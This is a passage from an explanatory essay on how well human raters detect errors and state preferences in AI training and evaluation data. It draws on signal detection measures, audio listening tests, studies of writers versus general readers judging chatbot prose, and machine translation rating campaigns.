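Measuring discrimination requires knowing where the errors are, which is easiest when they are added deliberately. A pharmacist could take a correct answer about paracetamol, change 180 milligrams to 360, and mix the altered answer in with the raters' ordinary work. Raters would mark whether each answer contains an error and also say which answer they prefer. The separate mark is useful because a rater might notice the wrong dose and still prefer that answer for its clarity.

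If a test counts only the errors that raters catch, a rater who marks every answer as wrong will get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, therefore also counts false alarms, which are correct statements that people wrongly change. It recommends including statements that are true but surprising, because an overly suspicious checker gets those wrong.

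Researchers combine the two counts into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of planted errors the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers they flag. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(30%) is −0.52.

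A rater who flags 70% of the errors and 30% of the correct answers has a d′ of 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. A rater who flags both at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whether that rate is 10% or 90%.

A second number, the criterion c, describes how readily the rater flags things. It is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, so it is negative for suspicious raters and positive for cautious ones. Here are three raters side by side:

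| Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.36 | −1.46 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Of the three raters, the one who catches 95% of the errors is the worst at telling errors from correct answers, and the one who catches only half is the best. Which of them a developer should hire depends on how serious a missed error would be. Telling the suspicious rater to flag less would often improve their ratings, but that instruction wouldn't teach anyone to recognize a wrong dose.

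In practice, a rater might see only ten planted errors and catch all of them. The formula then can't give a finite d′, because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The same correction applies to false alarms. For a rater who catches all ten errors and raises no false alarms on ten correct answers, the corrected d′ is about 3.4.

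A test with few planted errors gives an imprecise estimate even when the rater's score isn't perfect. If a rater catches seven out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Ten planted errors are enough to distinguish a rater who catches nearly all errors from one who catches almost none, but too few to rank two decent raters.

Like the anchors in a BS.1116 test, planted errors have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. They also have to include every kind of error the developer cares about.

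### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

It is hard to tell from published papers how many teams do any of this. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but mentioned training them for only 18.7%. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less about quality control than studies that used them to build datasets. Teams can train raters without reporting it, so these figures don't show how often training happens. But readers who want to know whether the raters could see the errors usually have only a description of who the raters were.

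Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used for RLHF may not reflect real preferences at all. They examined two existing datasets with scores from 0 to 100: PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. Neither dataset had planned repeats, so they used software to find very similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

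| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs found | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These headline numbers may partly reflect real differences between items, because similar items aren't identical. The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of those pairs, one prompt was worse than the other, so a gap was to be expected. In the other three, both prompts made the same request in different words. On those, 70.8% of the scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. This is probably the study's fairest measure of inconsistency, and it still shows a lot of it.

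Ghafouri and colleagues also found 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated exactly the same reply to the same prompt twice, with scores 35 points apart on average. These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected only cases with gaps of 15 points or more, but they do show how inconsistent a rater can be. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly chatbot reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater probably had no real preference to report.

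One rater in PluriHarms gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and a score of 0 to a request for a plan to maximize a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues think the rater made up a preference on the spot from the wording. But someone who doesn't know that boron slows a reactor down could easily read the second prompt as an ordinary engineering question. In that case, the rater's values are stable, but they don't know enough to see that the two requests are the same.

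Inconsistency also skewed the results toward lower harm scores. PluriHarms raters who were more consistent than the median gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The study doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Part of the pattern could also come from people who use one end of the scale. A rater who repeats one number as Dev does, but gives nearly every prompt 100, has little room to be inconsistent and will also have a very high average.

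Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't screen it out by recruiting a certain kind of person and would have to test people on the task. They warn that consistency checks miss anyone who misreads the question the same way each time. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developers meant "supportive", will pass every repeated question.

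### Raters who did not notice a swap

Another way to check raters is to ask them to explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if the choice they were explaining wasn't theirs, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and most then explained why they had chosen it.

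Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, participants saw the selected answer alone on a new page and were asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected, with a heading identifying it as their selection.

Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star that connected the name to the planet Venus, then saw a different answer that said Lucifer is a planet. They praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

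The 91% that went unnoticed doesn't mean that people had no idea what they had chosen. Wu also sorted the explanations by which answer they described:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people still gave reasons for their original choice while looking at the other answer. Some may have skimmed the page or assumed the swap was a glitch. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap later described the trick correctly in a questionnaire. Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly adopted the wrong answer. Language models did the initial sorting, followed by a manual check.

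The setup also made the swap hard to catch. The page showed one answer without its label, while many professional rating tools keep both answers on screen. In ordinary work nobody swaps the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that anything close to 91% of preference data is wrong. It does suggest that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater examined the answer, since the praise for the Lucifer answer reads as though the rater had checked it.

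### Strained raters: a proposal without measurements

A rater who can detect an error early in a long shift might miss it by the end. BS.1116 limits sessions to half an hour partly because tired listeners give worse grades. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that a similar effect could influence preference data, especially when the work involves violence, abuse or people in crisis. They suggest that raters under sustained stress may start to favor answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that comfort briefly before giving advice.

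The paper sets out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for testing them, but it reports no measurements. The evidence that reviewing content causes strain comes mostly from content moderators, who look at disturbing posts all day. There is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

Their arithmetic shows why the effect would matter if it exists. Suppose 20% of the choices come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 20% of 15, or 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce this shift. Checking agreement wouldn't help much either, because the strained raters would all lean the same way.

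The most direct test of the idea is whether a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Only the companies have records of who saw what and when, so outsiders can't run this test. A company could start by showing raters the same pair of answers at the beginning and end of a shift. It could also plant a few errors to measure whether raters get worse at spotting mistakes.

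## Where expert and untrained listeners differ

Expert listeners are scarce, and most people who buy a loudspeaker or make a phone call are not experts, so audio researchers have compared expert and untrained listeners on the same tests. In many comparisons, the two groups rank the systems alike and differ mainly in how harshly they grade. In others, they weigh qualities such as tone and the sense of space differently, which can change which system ranks first.

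Hiring more untrained raters can make up for their lack of skill if they rank outputs as experts would, but less consistently. If they weigh the qualities of an output differently, a larger group only gives a more precise estimate of a ranking that experts would dispute.

### The same order with more generous grades

Schinkel-Bielefeld, Lotze and Nagel (2013), in *Audio quality evaluation by experienced and inexperienced listeners*, ran MUSHRA tests with 13 experienced and 11 inexperienced listeners, using five speech and audio codecs that varied widely in quality. The inexperienced listeners graded everything except the hidden reference at least 10% higher than the experienced listeners did, but the two groups rarely ranked the codecs differently. A simple rescaling aligned the two sets of grades.

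The hidden reference is probably an exception because both groups could recognize it. The groups agreed on the top of the scale but not on how far below it the codecs belonged. The grades alone can't show whether the inexperienced listeners missed some of the faults or heard them and minded less.

The inexperienced listeners' average grades for the poorer codecs were also much less certain. Having 11 listeners instead of 13 would widen the margin of error by only about 9%, so most of the extra uncertainty must come from the listeners themselves.

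In preference data, the same pattern would show up as votes closer to even. Suppose experts pick codec X over codec Y 95% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a gap of three points. Untrained listeners, who often can't hear the difference, might pick X only 73% of the time, for a gap of one point. Both groups put X first, but X's lead looks much smaller in the untrained group's data.

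### Olive's loudspeaker tests

Listeners in codec tests can compare what they hear with an original, but listeners in loudspeaker tests usually can't. They only say which sound they like, so taste plays a larger part, as it does when people compare chatbot answers. One might therefore expect experts to have unusual preferences.

Over 18 months, Sean Olive, a researcher at the audio company Harman, compared a panel of 12 trained listeners with 256 untrained ones, who were audio retailers, marketing and sales staff, professional audio reviewers or college students (*Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners*, 2003). They all listened to four pieces of music and rated the same four loudspeakers on an 11-point scale. The tests were double-blind, and a machine moved each loudspeaker into the same position before it played (Olive, *Do Untrained Listeners Prefer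 the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?*, 2008).

All the groups had broadly the same preferences. They gave the highest ratings to the loudspeakers that reproduced low and high sounds most evenly, including for listeners off to one side. The trained panel was more critical, and according to an earlier paper with the same title, the panel's members tended to use the lower half of the scale.

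The groups differed much more in skill. Olive measured this with the F-statistic, which works much like eGauge's discrimination score. Olive (2008), in *Differences in Performances of Trained Versus Untrained Listeners*, gives each group's average as a percentage of the trained panel's:

| Group | Average F-statistic |
|---|---|
| Trained listeners | 100% |
| Audio retailers | 35% |
| Professional audio reviewers | 20% |
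| Marketing and sales staff | 10% |
| College students | 4% |

The reviewers judged sound for a living but did worse than the retailers. A company that hired raters by job title would probably have picked the reviewers. The students gave all four loudspeakers very similar and very high ratings. Olive suggests that the students had grown used to compressed music on cheap earbuds, but calls this pure speculation.

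Even a group as unskilled as the students can reach the right order if it is large enough. Olive cites estimates that one trained listener is worth eight or more untrained ones, so a company can choose between a small trained panel and a large untrained one.

Olive concludes that companies can safely extrapolate trained listeners' preferences to consumers. The study is good evidence against the idea that training gives people peculiar tastes in loudspeakers, but three of the four untrained groups worked in audio. The students, who were the closest to the general public, barely distinguished between the loudspeakers.

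### Crowdworkers and generative speech codecs

The choice of listeners matters more with newer codecs. A traditional codec stores a simplified version of the sound, while a generative codec stores a compact description from which a neural network re-creates the speech. The result can differ from the original in ways that nobody minds, which makes software that estimates quality by comparing the two less reliable. Scores from one such program, ViSQOL, had a correlation of 0.69 with listeners' grades for traditional codecs but only 0.30 for neural codecs.

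Those figures come from Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*. The Cisco researchers wanted to know whether paid crowdworkers could replace experts in testing these codecs. They used 40 recordings of English speech and four codecs, two based on neural networks (Webex AI Codec and EnCodec) and two traditional (Opus and EVS). In-house expert listeners took the test in a quiet room with wired headphones, giving four to six votes per file. The team also ran the test on two crowdwork websites, Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and repeated it on both several months later.

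Crowdworkers needed at least 100 completed tasks and a success rate above 97%. They then answered questions about their hearing and equipment, identified spoken digits in noise, and had three attempts at a practice question. To pass, they had to rank the original highest and the anchor lowest.

The researchers also made the test easier. They shortened the clips to about six seconds, removed the control that repeats part of a clip, and advised against asking crowdworkers to compare more than six versions at once. In a pilot, participants struggled with a muffled anchor because muffling was unlike the codecs' faults, so the team replaced it with speech compressed very heavily with Opus.

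Both crowds put the codecs in the same overall order as the experts. The correlations compare average grades for each recording and codec:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Experts and Prolific | 0.95 in both runs |
| Experts and MTurk | 0.89 and 0.90 |
| Prolific, first and second runs | 0.98 |
| MTurk, first and second runs | 0.99 |

Prolific's grades were also close to the experts' in absolute terms, while MTurk's bunched near the top of the scale, a ceiling effect. MTurk's grades agreed almost perfectly between runs but less well with the experts', so repeating the test would not have revealed that they were too generous. MTurk also needed more responses for stable results, about 25 per item compared with about 15 on Prolific.

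This is encouraging for a team that wants to compare codecs every week, but the test was not hard. It had only four codecs, with clear gaps between them, so listeners could produce a high correlation by getting those gaps right. The correlation would probably be lower for four slightly different versions of one codec, which developers often need to compare.

Lechler and colleagues also removed unusual grades automatically. ITU's MUSHRA standard uses the same statistical rule only to choose which grades to investigate. Automatic removal saves work and removes careless grades, but it can delete the grade of the only crowdworker who noticed a fault.

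Some of the gap between the crowds and the experts could be the experts' error. Their average is noisy because it comes from four to six votes, and the paper calls the in-house listeners experts without reporting a test of their skill.

### How experts listen

Experts hear better than untrained listeners, and they also examine clips differently. In the 2013 tests, Schinkel-Bielefeld and colleagues recorded how people used the controls. Experienced listeners set more than twice as many loops, which repeat a chosen part of a clip, as inexperienced ones, and they switched between codecs more often. They also spent longer on the high-quality codecs, where faults are hardest to find.

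A loop helps because many faults are brief. The pre-echo before a castanet click lasts a fraction of a second, and a listener who plays ten seconds of music may have forgotten it by the end. Repeating only the click, first from the original and then from the codec, lets the listener compare the two sounds while they still remember both.

Untrained listeners can improve with training. In *Training listeners for multi-channel audio quality evaluation in MUSHRA*, Schinkel-Bielefeld (2016) designed a course for listeners with no technical background. Experts marked the short sections they had concentrated on and described the faults they heard there. The trainees studied these comments, received general advice on how to take a MUSHRA test, and got feedback after each rating. Their performance improved during the session and did not drop when they repeated the test without the comments or moved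 on to new clips. They also set more playback loops and compared the clips with the original more often.

The trainees did no worse on clips they had never heard, so they seem to have learned what to listen for and how to search for it, not just memorized where the faults were. A test in the same course can't show how long the improvement lasts.

*Audio Quality Evaluation in MUSHRA Tests* (Schinkel-Bielefeld, 2017) found that for some clips, listeners who looped different sections gave significantly different grades. Two skilled listeners may therefore disagree because one focused on the castanets and the other on the voice. Asking each which section they used would often explain the disagreement better than calling one of them unreliable.

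Removing loops from the Cisco test made the task simpler for crowdworkers, who rarely use them, but it also took away one of the main tools for finding small faults. Crowdworkers who listen without loops are suited to finding faults that people notice on a normal listen.

### When listeners weigh qualities differently

Listeners can care about several qualities of surround sound. In research on surround recordings, the University of Surrey's *Reports on Progress* separates timbral fidelity, which is how closely the tone of a sound matches the original, from two kinds of spatial fidelity. One covers the positions of sounds between the front loudspeakers, and the other covers everything to the sides and behind. Another rating, basic audio quality, covers every difference the listener can detect.

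In *Relationships between experienced listener ratings of multichannel audio quality*, Rumsey, Zielinski and colleagues (2005) tested whether experienced listeners' ratings could predict what many untrained listeners would like. The researchers degraded surround recordings by cutting off part of the frequency range, which harms the tone, and by mixing the sound down to fewer channels, which harms the sense of space.

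A simple formula based on the experienced listeners' overall quality ratings predicted the untrained listeners' preferences adequately. A formula based on the experienced listeners' separate ratings of tone and space did better, because the two groups weighted these qualities differently when they judged overall quality.

When a broadcaster can't transmit everything, engineers have to choose between sending more channels and keeping the full range of frequencies. Zielinski, Rumsey and colleagues (2005) found that tonal fidelity affected experienced listeners' ratings of basic audio quality more than spatial fidelity did, and concluded that broadcasters should keep the full range and send fewer channels. A companion paper, *On the relative importance of spatial and timbral fidelities* (2005), also found that tonal fidelity had the larger effect, although spatial fidelity still accounted for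 a substantial part of the ratings.

Whether that advice suits the audience depends on the audience's weights. Here is an invented example with two versions of a recording:

| | Tone | Space | Overall, if tone counts for 70% | Overall, if tone counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer channels, full frequency range | 90 | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| All channels, reduced frequency range | 50 | 90 | 62 | 74 |

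Both listeners hear the same things and give the same ratings for tone and space, but they prefer different versions. The preferred version changes when the weight on tone falls below about 56%. Two groups that gave tone weights of 80% and 60% would still prefer the same version, so different weights don't always lead to different choices.

In *Evaluation of Spatial Audio Reproduction Methods (Part 2)*, Francombe, Brookes and colleagues (2017) found that experienced and inexperienced listeners both preferred systems with more spatial content, and that systems with five and nine channels did best. Seven experienced and eight inexperienced listeners compared eight ways of playing the same material, from a small computer loudspeaker to a 22-channel system. The experienced listeners were final-year sound recording students who had taken a course in ear training.

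The listeners in this study made pairwise choices, as raters do in RLHF, so the researchers could check whether the choices were consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. For a typical piece of audio, experienced listeners contradicted themselves in about two of the 56 possible groups of three among the eight systems, and inexperienced listeners in about three. When the same pair came up again, experienced listeners changed their choice 21% of the time and inexperienced listeners 25%. With so few listeners in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Ear training may make people much better at hearing faults without making their preferences much more consistent.

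Training may also teach people what a recording is supposed to sound like. Beresford, in *Novel Spatial Audio Scenes*, observes that surround releases of classical music often keep to traditional recording practices and avoid creative opportunities. Beresford, Rumsey and Zielinski (2006) asked trained and untrained listeners to assess recordings that tried something new. Untrained listeners linked whether a recording was worth buying to how creative it was, while trained listeners linked it to how conventional it was.

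Olive, by contrast, found that trained and untrained listeners had largely similar preferences in loudspeakers. A loudspeaker only has to reproduce a recording, and an uneven one makes every recording sound wrong. No such standard exists for where an orchestra should sit in a surround mix, so years of hearing it in front can easily lead listeners to prefer it there. A record label that asked only trained listeners might reject a mix that its customers would have bought.

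### Music from generative models

Generated music also has no original to compare it with. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) played clips from two music generators, Suno and Stable Audio, to 178 people. Each person rated how much they liked 18 clips, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated their own musical competence, for example by saying how well they could tell when an instrument was out of tune.

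Competence made almost no difference to liking once the researchers controlled for people's other characteristics. A favorable attitude to AI predicted higher ratings, even among participants who weren't told whether a person or a program had made each clip. The generator had a larger effect, and Suno's clips scored about 0.6 points higher.

Stammer and colleagues cite two earlier studies, both from 2021, that found differences. Tubadji and colleagues found that music experts were more critical of AI-generated pieces than other listeners were, and Moura and Maw found that professionals responded with less feeling. The music generators of 2021 were much weaker, so the experts may have been reacting to faults that newer systems no longer produce. The 2025 study may also have had too few real experts to show a difference, since it recruited students and Prolific users and relied on their own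 reports of their skill.

Neither result shows who can hear errors in generated music. A listener can like a song without noticing a wrong note in the bass, and even a trained musician who hears the note may still like the song. A developer who wants to remove wrong notes therefore has to ask raters about them separately, as with wrong doses.

### When untrained listeners can stand in for experts

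Untrained listeners are a reasonable substitute for experts when the faults are large and familiar and the only question is which system is better. Most people know what a muffled phone call sounds like, and enough of them will rank it below a clear one. They are much less likely to recognize pre-echo. Even a large fault can be unfamiliar if it comes from a generative codec, which might turn one consonant into another without adding any noise.

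The systems also have to differ mainly in one respect. If one codec harms the tone and another harms the sense of space, their ranking depends on how much weight listeners give each quality. A company that wants to please the public should take those weights from the public, though it can still use experts to measure the damage to each quality. This is roughly what Rumsey and colleagues' better formula did.

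Training a model demands more of ratings than choosing between finished codecs does, because the size of the gaps between ratings matters as well as their order. Suppose untrained raters mildly dislike a fault and strongly like a warm voice. A reward model fitted to their choices may score a warm voice with the fault above a plain voice without it, even if experts would reject the faulty one. In writing, the order can reverse between expert and untrained raters, so even the choice between finished systems may depend on who rates them.

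Before relying on a crowd, a developer can check for these differences by having a few tested experts judge a sample of the same pairs, including some where the outputs are close in quality. If the crowd agrees with the experts only on the easy pairs, it can still screen out bad systems, but experts will have to choose among the good ones. The developer should repeat the check whenever the systems improve.

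## Where expert and untrained judges differ on text, images and code

Untrained listeners usually rank codecs and loudspeakers in the same order as experts, even if they grade more generously, but untrained readers can rank writing in the opposite order. In one large experiment, trained writers preferred passages by people to passages by chatbots, while general readers shown the same pairs preferred the chatbots' passages. Using one group's preferences instead of the other's would have trained a model in the opposite direction.

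### Fifty authors, imitated by writers and chatbots

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether language models can imitate famous authors as well as trained writers can. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The writers count as experts by their credentials, since nobody tested whether they could detect any particular fault.

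The writers and three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by an author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a scene. They then wrote up to 450 words in that style. The 50 authors included Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three writers imitated each author, and the researchers paired each of their 150 passages with one by a chatbot.

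The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They held back the original passage that the model would have to imitate. This gave another 90 pairs.

The same 28 writers judged the pairs without knowing who or what had written them, and never judged their own work. So did 516 college-educated readers recruited through Prolific. Each pair went to three writers and to about 20 general readers. For some judgments, readers chose the better-written passage. For others, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its style. The study collected 10,920 judgments in all:

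| Passages | Readers | Better written: odds ratio | Chose AI | Closer in style: odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI | MFA writers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted AI | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI | MFA writers | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned AI | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds of an event are how often it happens divided by how often it doesn't. If readers pick the AI passage 26.5% of the time, its odds are 26.5 to 73.5, or 0.36, and the human passage's odds are 73.5 to 26.5, or 2.77. The odds ratio in this study is the AI passage's odds divided by the human passage's, which gives 0.13. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 means readers preferred the AI passage.

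Because this calculation uses both sets of odds, it makes preferences look stronger than they are. A ratio of 0.13 means that the writers chose the human passage about three times out of four, not by eight votes to one as the number might suggest. The percentages in the table are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way.

In the Bradley–Terry model, prompted AI text scored about one point below human text based on the writers' choices and 0.3 points above it based on the general readers' choices. Each pair had 19 general readers and only three writers, so combining their votes obscures the writers' strong preference for human text and favors the AI passages by about 53% to 47%.

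### Agreement within each group

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how often readers agreed with others in their own group using kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. For the quality of prompted passages, κ was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI passage, two writers would agree on 61% of pairs by chance, and they agreed on about 77%. Two general readers would agree on 51% by chance, and they agreed on about 55%.

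The general readers' κ was only 0.08, so one reader's vote is a poor predictor of another's. These readers probably shared a slight preference for the AI's style and otherwise liked different things, since random choices would not have given the AI a clear lead across 2,850 judgments.

The writers agreed even more after fine-tuning, with a κ of 0.67 for quality, although they chose the AI passage only 58% of the time. They must have largely agreed on which AI passages were better than the human passages paired with them and which were worse, so the nearly even split doesn't imply indifference.

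### Clichés and easy reading

Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted chatbots as AI-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Among the prompted passages, the writers tended to reject those that Pangram rated as most like AI, while general readers did not mark them down.

Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's scores and the writers' choices, and that clichés and two other features of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés fell to 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the writers' preferences changed because fine-tuning removed the quirks of AI prose. The data fit that explanation, but the features they measured leave about three quarters of the original link unexplained.

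The readers also had to explain their choices. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyzes these explanations from the same 28 writers and a smaller group of 131 general readers. The general readers tended to reward passages that were fluent, clearly organized and easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. The writers gave longer explanations, quoted more lines, and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the rhythm of the sentences. They also objected to prose that explained what the characters' actions already showed.

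In one pair of passages, a writer praised one for its distinctive narrator, whose internet slang suited the main character. A general reader found the same passage hard to grasp and had to reread it. Writers could also prefer easy prose. After learning which passages were AI-generated, one writer said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more unusual one.

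This smaller analysis counts majority votes, which makes the writers look more united. At least two of the three writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, while individual writers did so about 73% of the time. The smaller analysis found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but in the larger sample general readers still favored the AI significantly more than the writers did.

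### Did the general readers make a mistake?

The choice between plain and difficult prose is a matter of taste, so a reader who picks a story because it is easy to follow has not overlooked anything. General readers are also closer to the public that buys books, which in Coyne's terms gives them a say as representatives of the people who will read the result. The writers' standards may partly reflect their training, much as trained listeners linked a recording's worth to how conventional it was. The human passages came from people with the same training, which may have helped those passages with these judges, but it can't have helped much, since the same judges preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing.

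On the other hand, a phrase is a cliché only to someone who has seen it many times. General readers may enjoy a figure of speech that a chatbot often uses, then tire of it after 50 more answers. The ITU argues similarly that experts in sound hear now what the public will learn to hear later. If the same is true of prose, the writers' votes predict what general readers will eventually think. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment read the same chatbot's answers for months.

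Whether a rater's choice was a mistake also depends on what the rater was asked. One general reader complained about an imitation of David Foster Wallace: "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" That is a reasonable matter of taste if the reader was choosing the better-written passage, but it would be a mistake if the reader was choosing the one closer to Wallace, who is known for very long sentences.

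Pointing out the clichés to general readers and asking them to choose again would help show whether they like easy prose or just miss its clichés. Correcting the dose would be a similar test for the paracetamol answers. Until someone runs the test on prose, it seems fairer to treat the preference as taste. A company whose chatbot serves the public shouldn't train it only to please MFA graduates, but it could ask the graduates to mark clichés and then ask general readers whether the clichés bother them.

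### Translation in 2020: professionals and crowdworkers

A translation can be checked against the original, so its errors are less a matter of taste. If a contract ends in May and the translation gives the end date as March, the translation is wrong even if it reads smoothly.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year using large numbers of human ratings. In 2019, crowdworkers supplied about two thirds of them. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) warned that this might be a problem, citing earlier evidence that crowdworkers accept subtle errors more readily than professional translators do.

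In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same translations from WMT's 2020 campaign on a scale from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. A separate group of professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), highlighting each error, naming its type and marking it as major or minor. Most major errors added five points and most minor ones added one, so a lower total is better.

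Here are five of the ten translations from Chinese into English, with each one's rank among the ten in brackets:

| Translation | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
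| Online-B | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

The professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine translations, whichever rating method they used, while the crowd workers ranked a machine translation system first and one of the human translations seventh. Both groups ranked the same system last.

Much of this apparent reversal could be noise, since only 0.08 points separate the crowd's favorite from its seventh choice, and each passage received one crowdworker rating and three professional ratings. The crowd's clearer failure was barely noticing differences that the professionals found large. The professionals gave the crowd's favorite about 50% more error points than either human translation.

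A bias appears more clearly in the English–German data. One of the human translations was a paraphrase in which linguists had changed the wording and sentence structure as much as they could. The professionals ranked it third, behind two ordinary human translations and ahead of every machine translation, while the crowdworkers ranked it fifth, below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. A rater can check a literal translation almost word by word, but recognizing that a freer sentence means the same thing takes a good command of both languages. Preference data with this bias would teach a model to translate stiffly, even if each rater worked carefully.

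### What translation campaigns do now

WMT has since moved to professional annotators. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that professionals rated systems in about 15 language pairs. Most pairs used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters highlight errors and mark each as major or minor, without naming its type, then give a score from 0 to 100. Two pairs used the more detailed MQM.

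For its next campaign, WMT (2026) planned to switch to a version that shows raters several translations of the same text side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had tested this version in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators working from English into Japanese. Raters took 54 seconds per passage when they saw three translations at once and 78 seconds when they saw one at a time. They also agreed with one another somewhat more. However, they marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, although the side-by-side view is partly meant to help raters notice errors in one translation after seeing them in another.

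Hiring professionals doesn't help much if they have to rush. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, collected new ratings of English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign. Their results for one translated passage were:

| Raters | Median time | Errors marked |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house raters fluent in English | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
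| 13 professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The professional translators had passed a test and an interview. They also used a more detailed method than the others, which may have led them to mark more errors. The fairest comparison is between the other two groups, who worked under almost the same instructions. The in-house raters marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters, but they also spent more than four times as long, so the study can't separate the effect of skill from that of time. Popov and colleagues complain that raters in large evaluations are often described simply as experts, with little information about their qualifications.

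WMT's raters marked only 21% of the errors that the professional translators marked, while the professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters marked. This strongly suggests that WMT's raters missed many errors, though marking more errors doesn't necessarily mean being right more often. The professionals also failed to mark 35% of what the in-house raters had marked. Some of those marks were probably false alarms, and others may have been errors that the professionals missed. The study can't show which were which because no known errors had been planted in the text.

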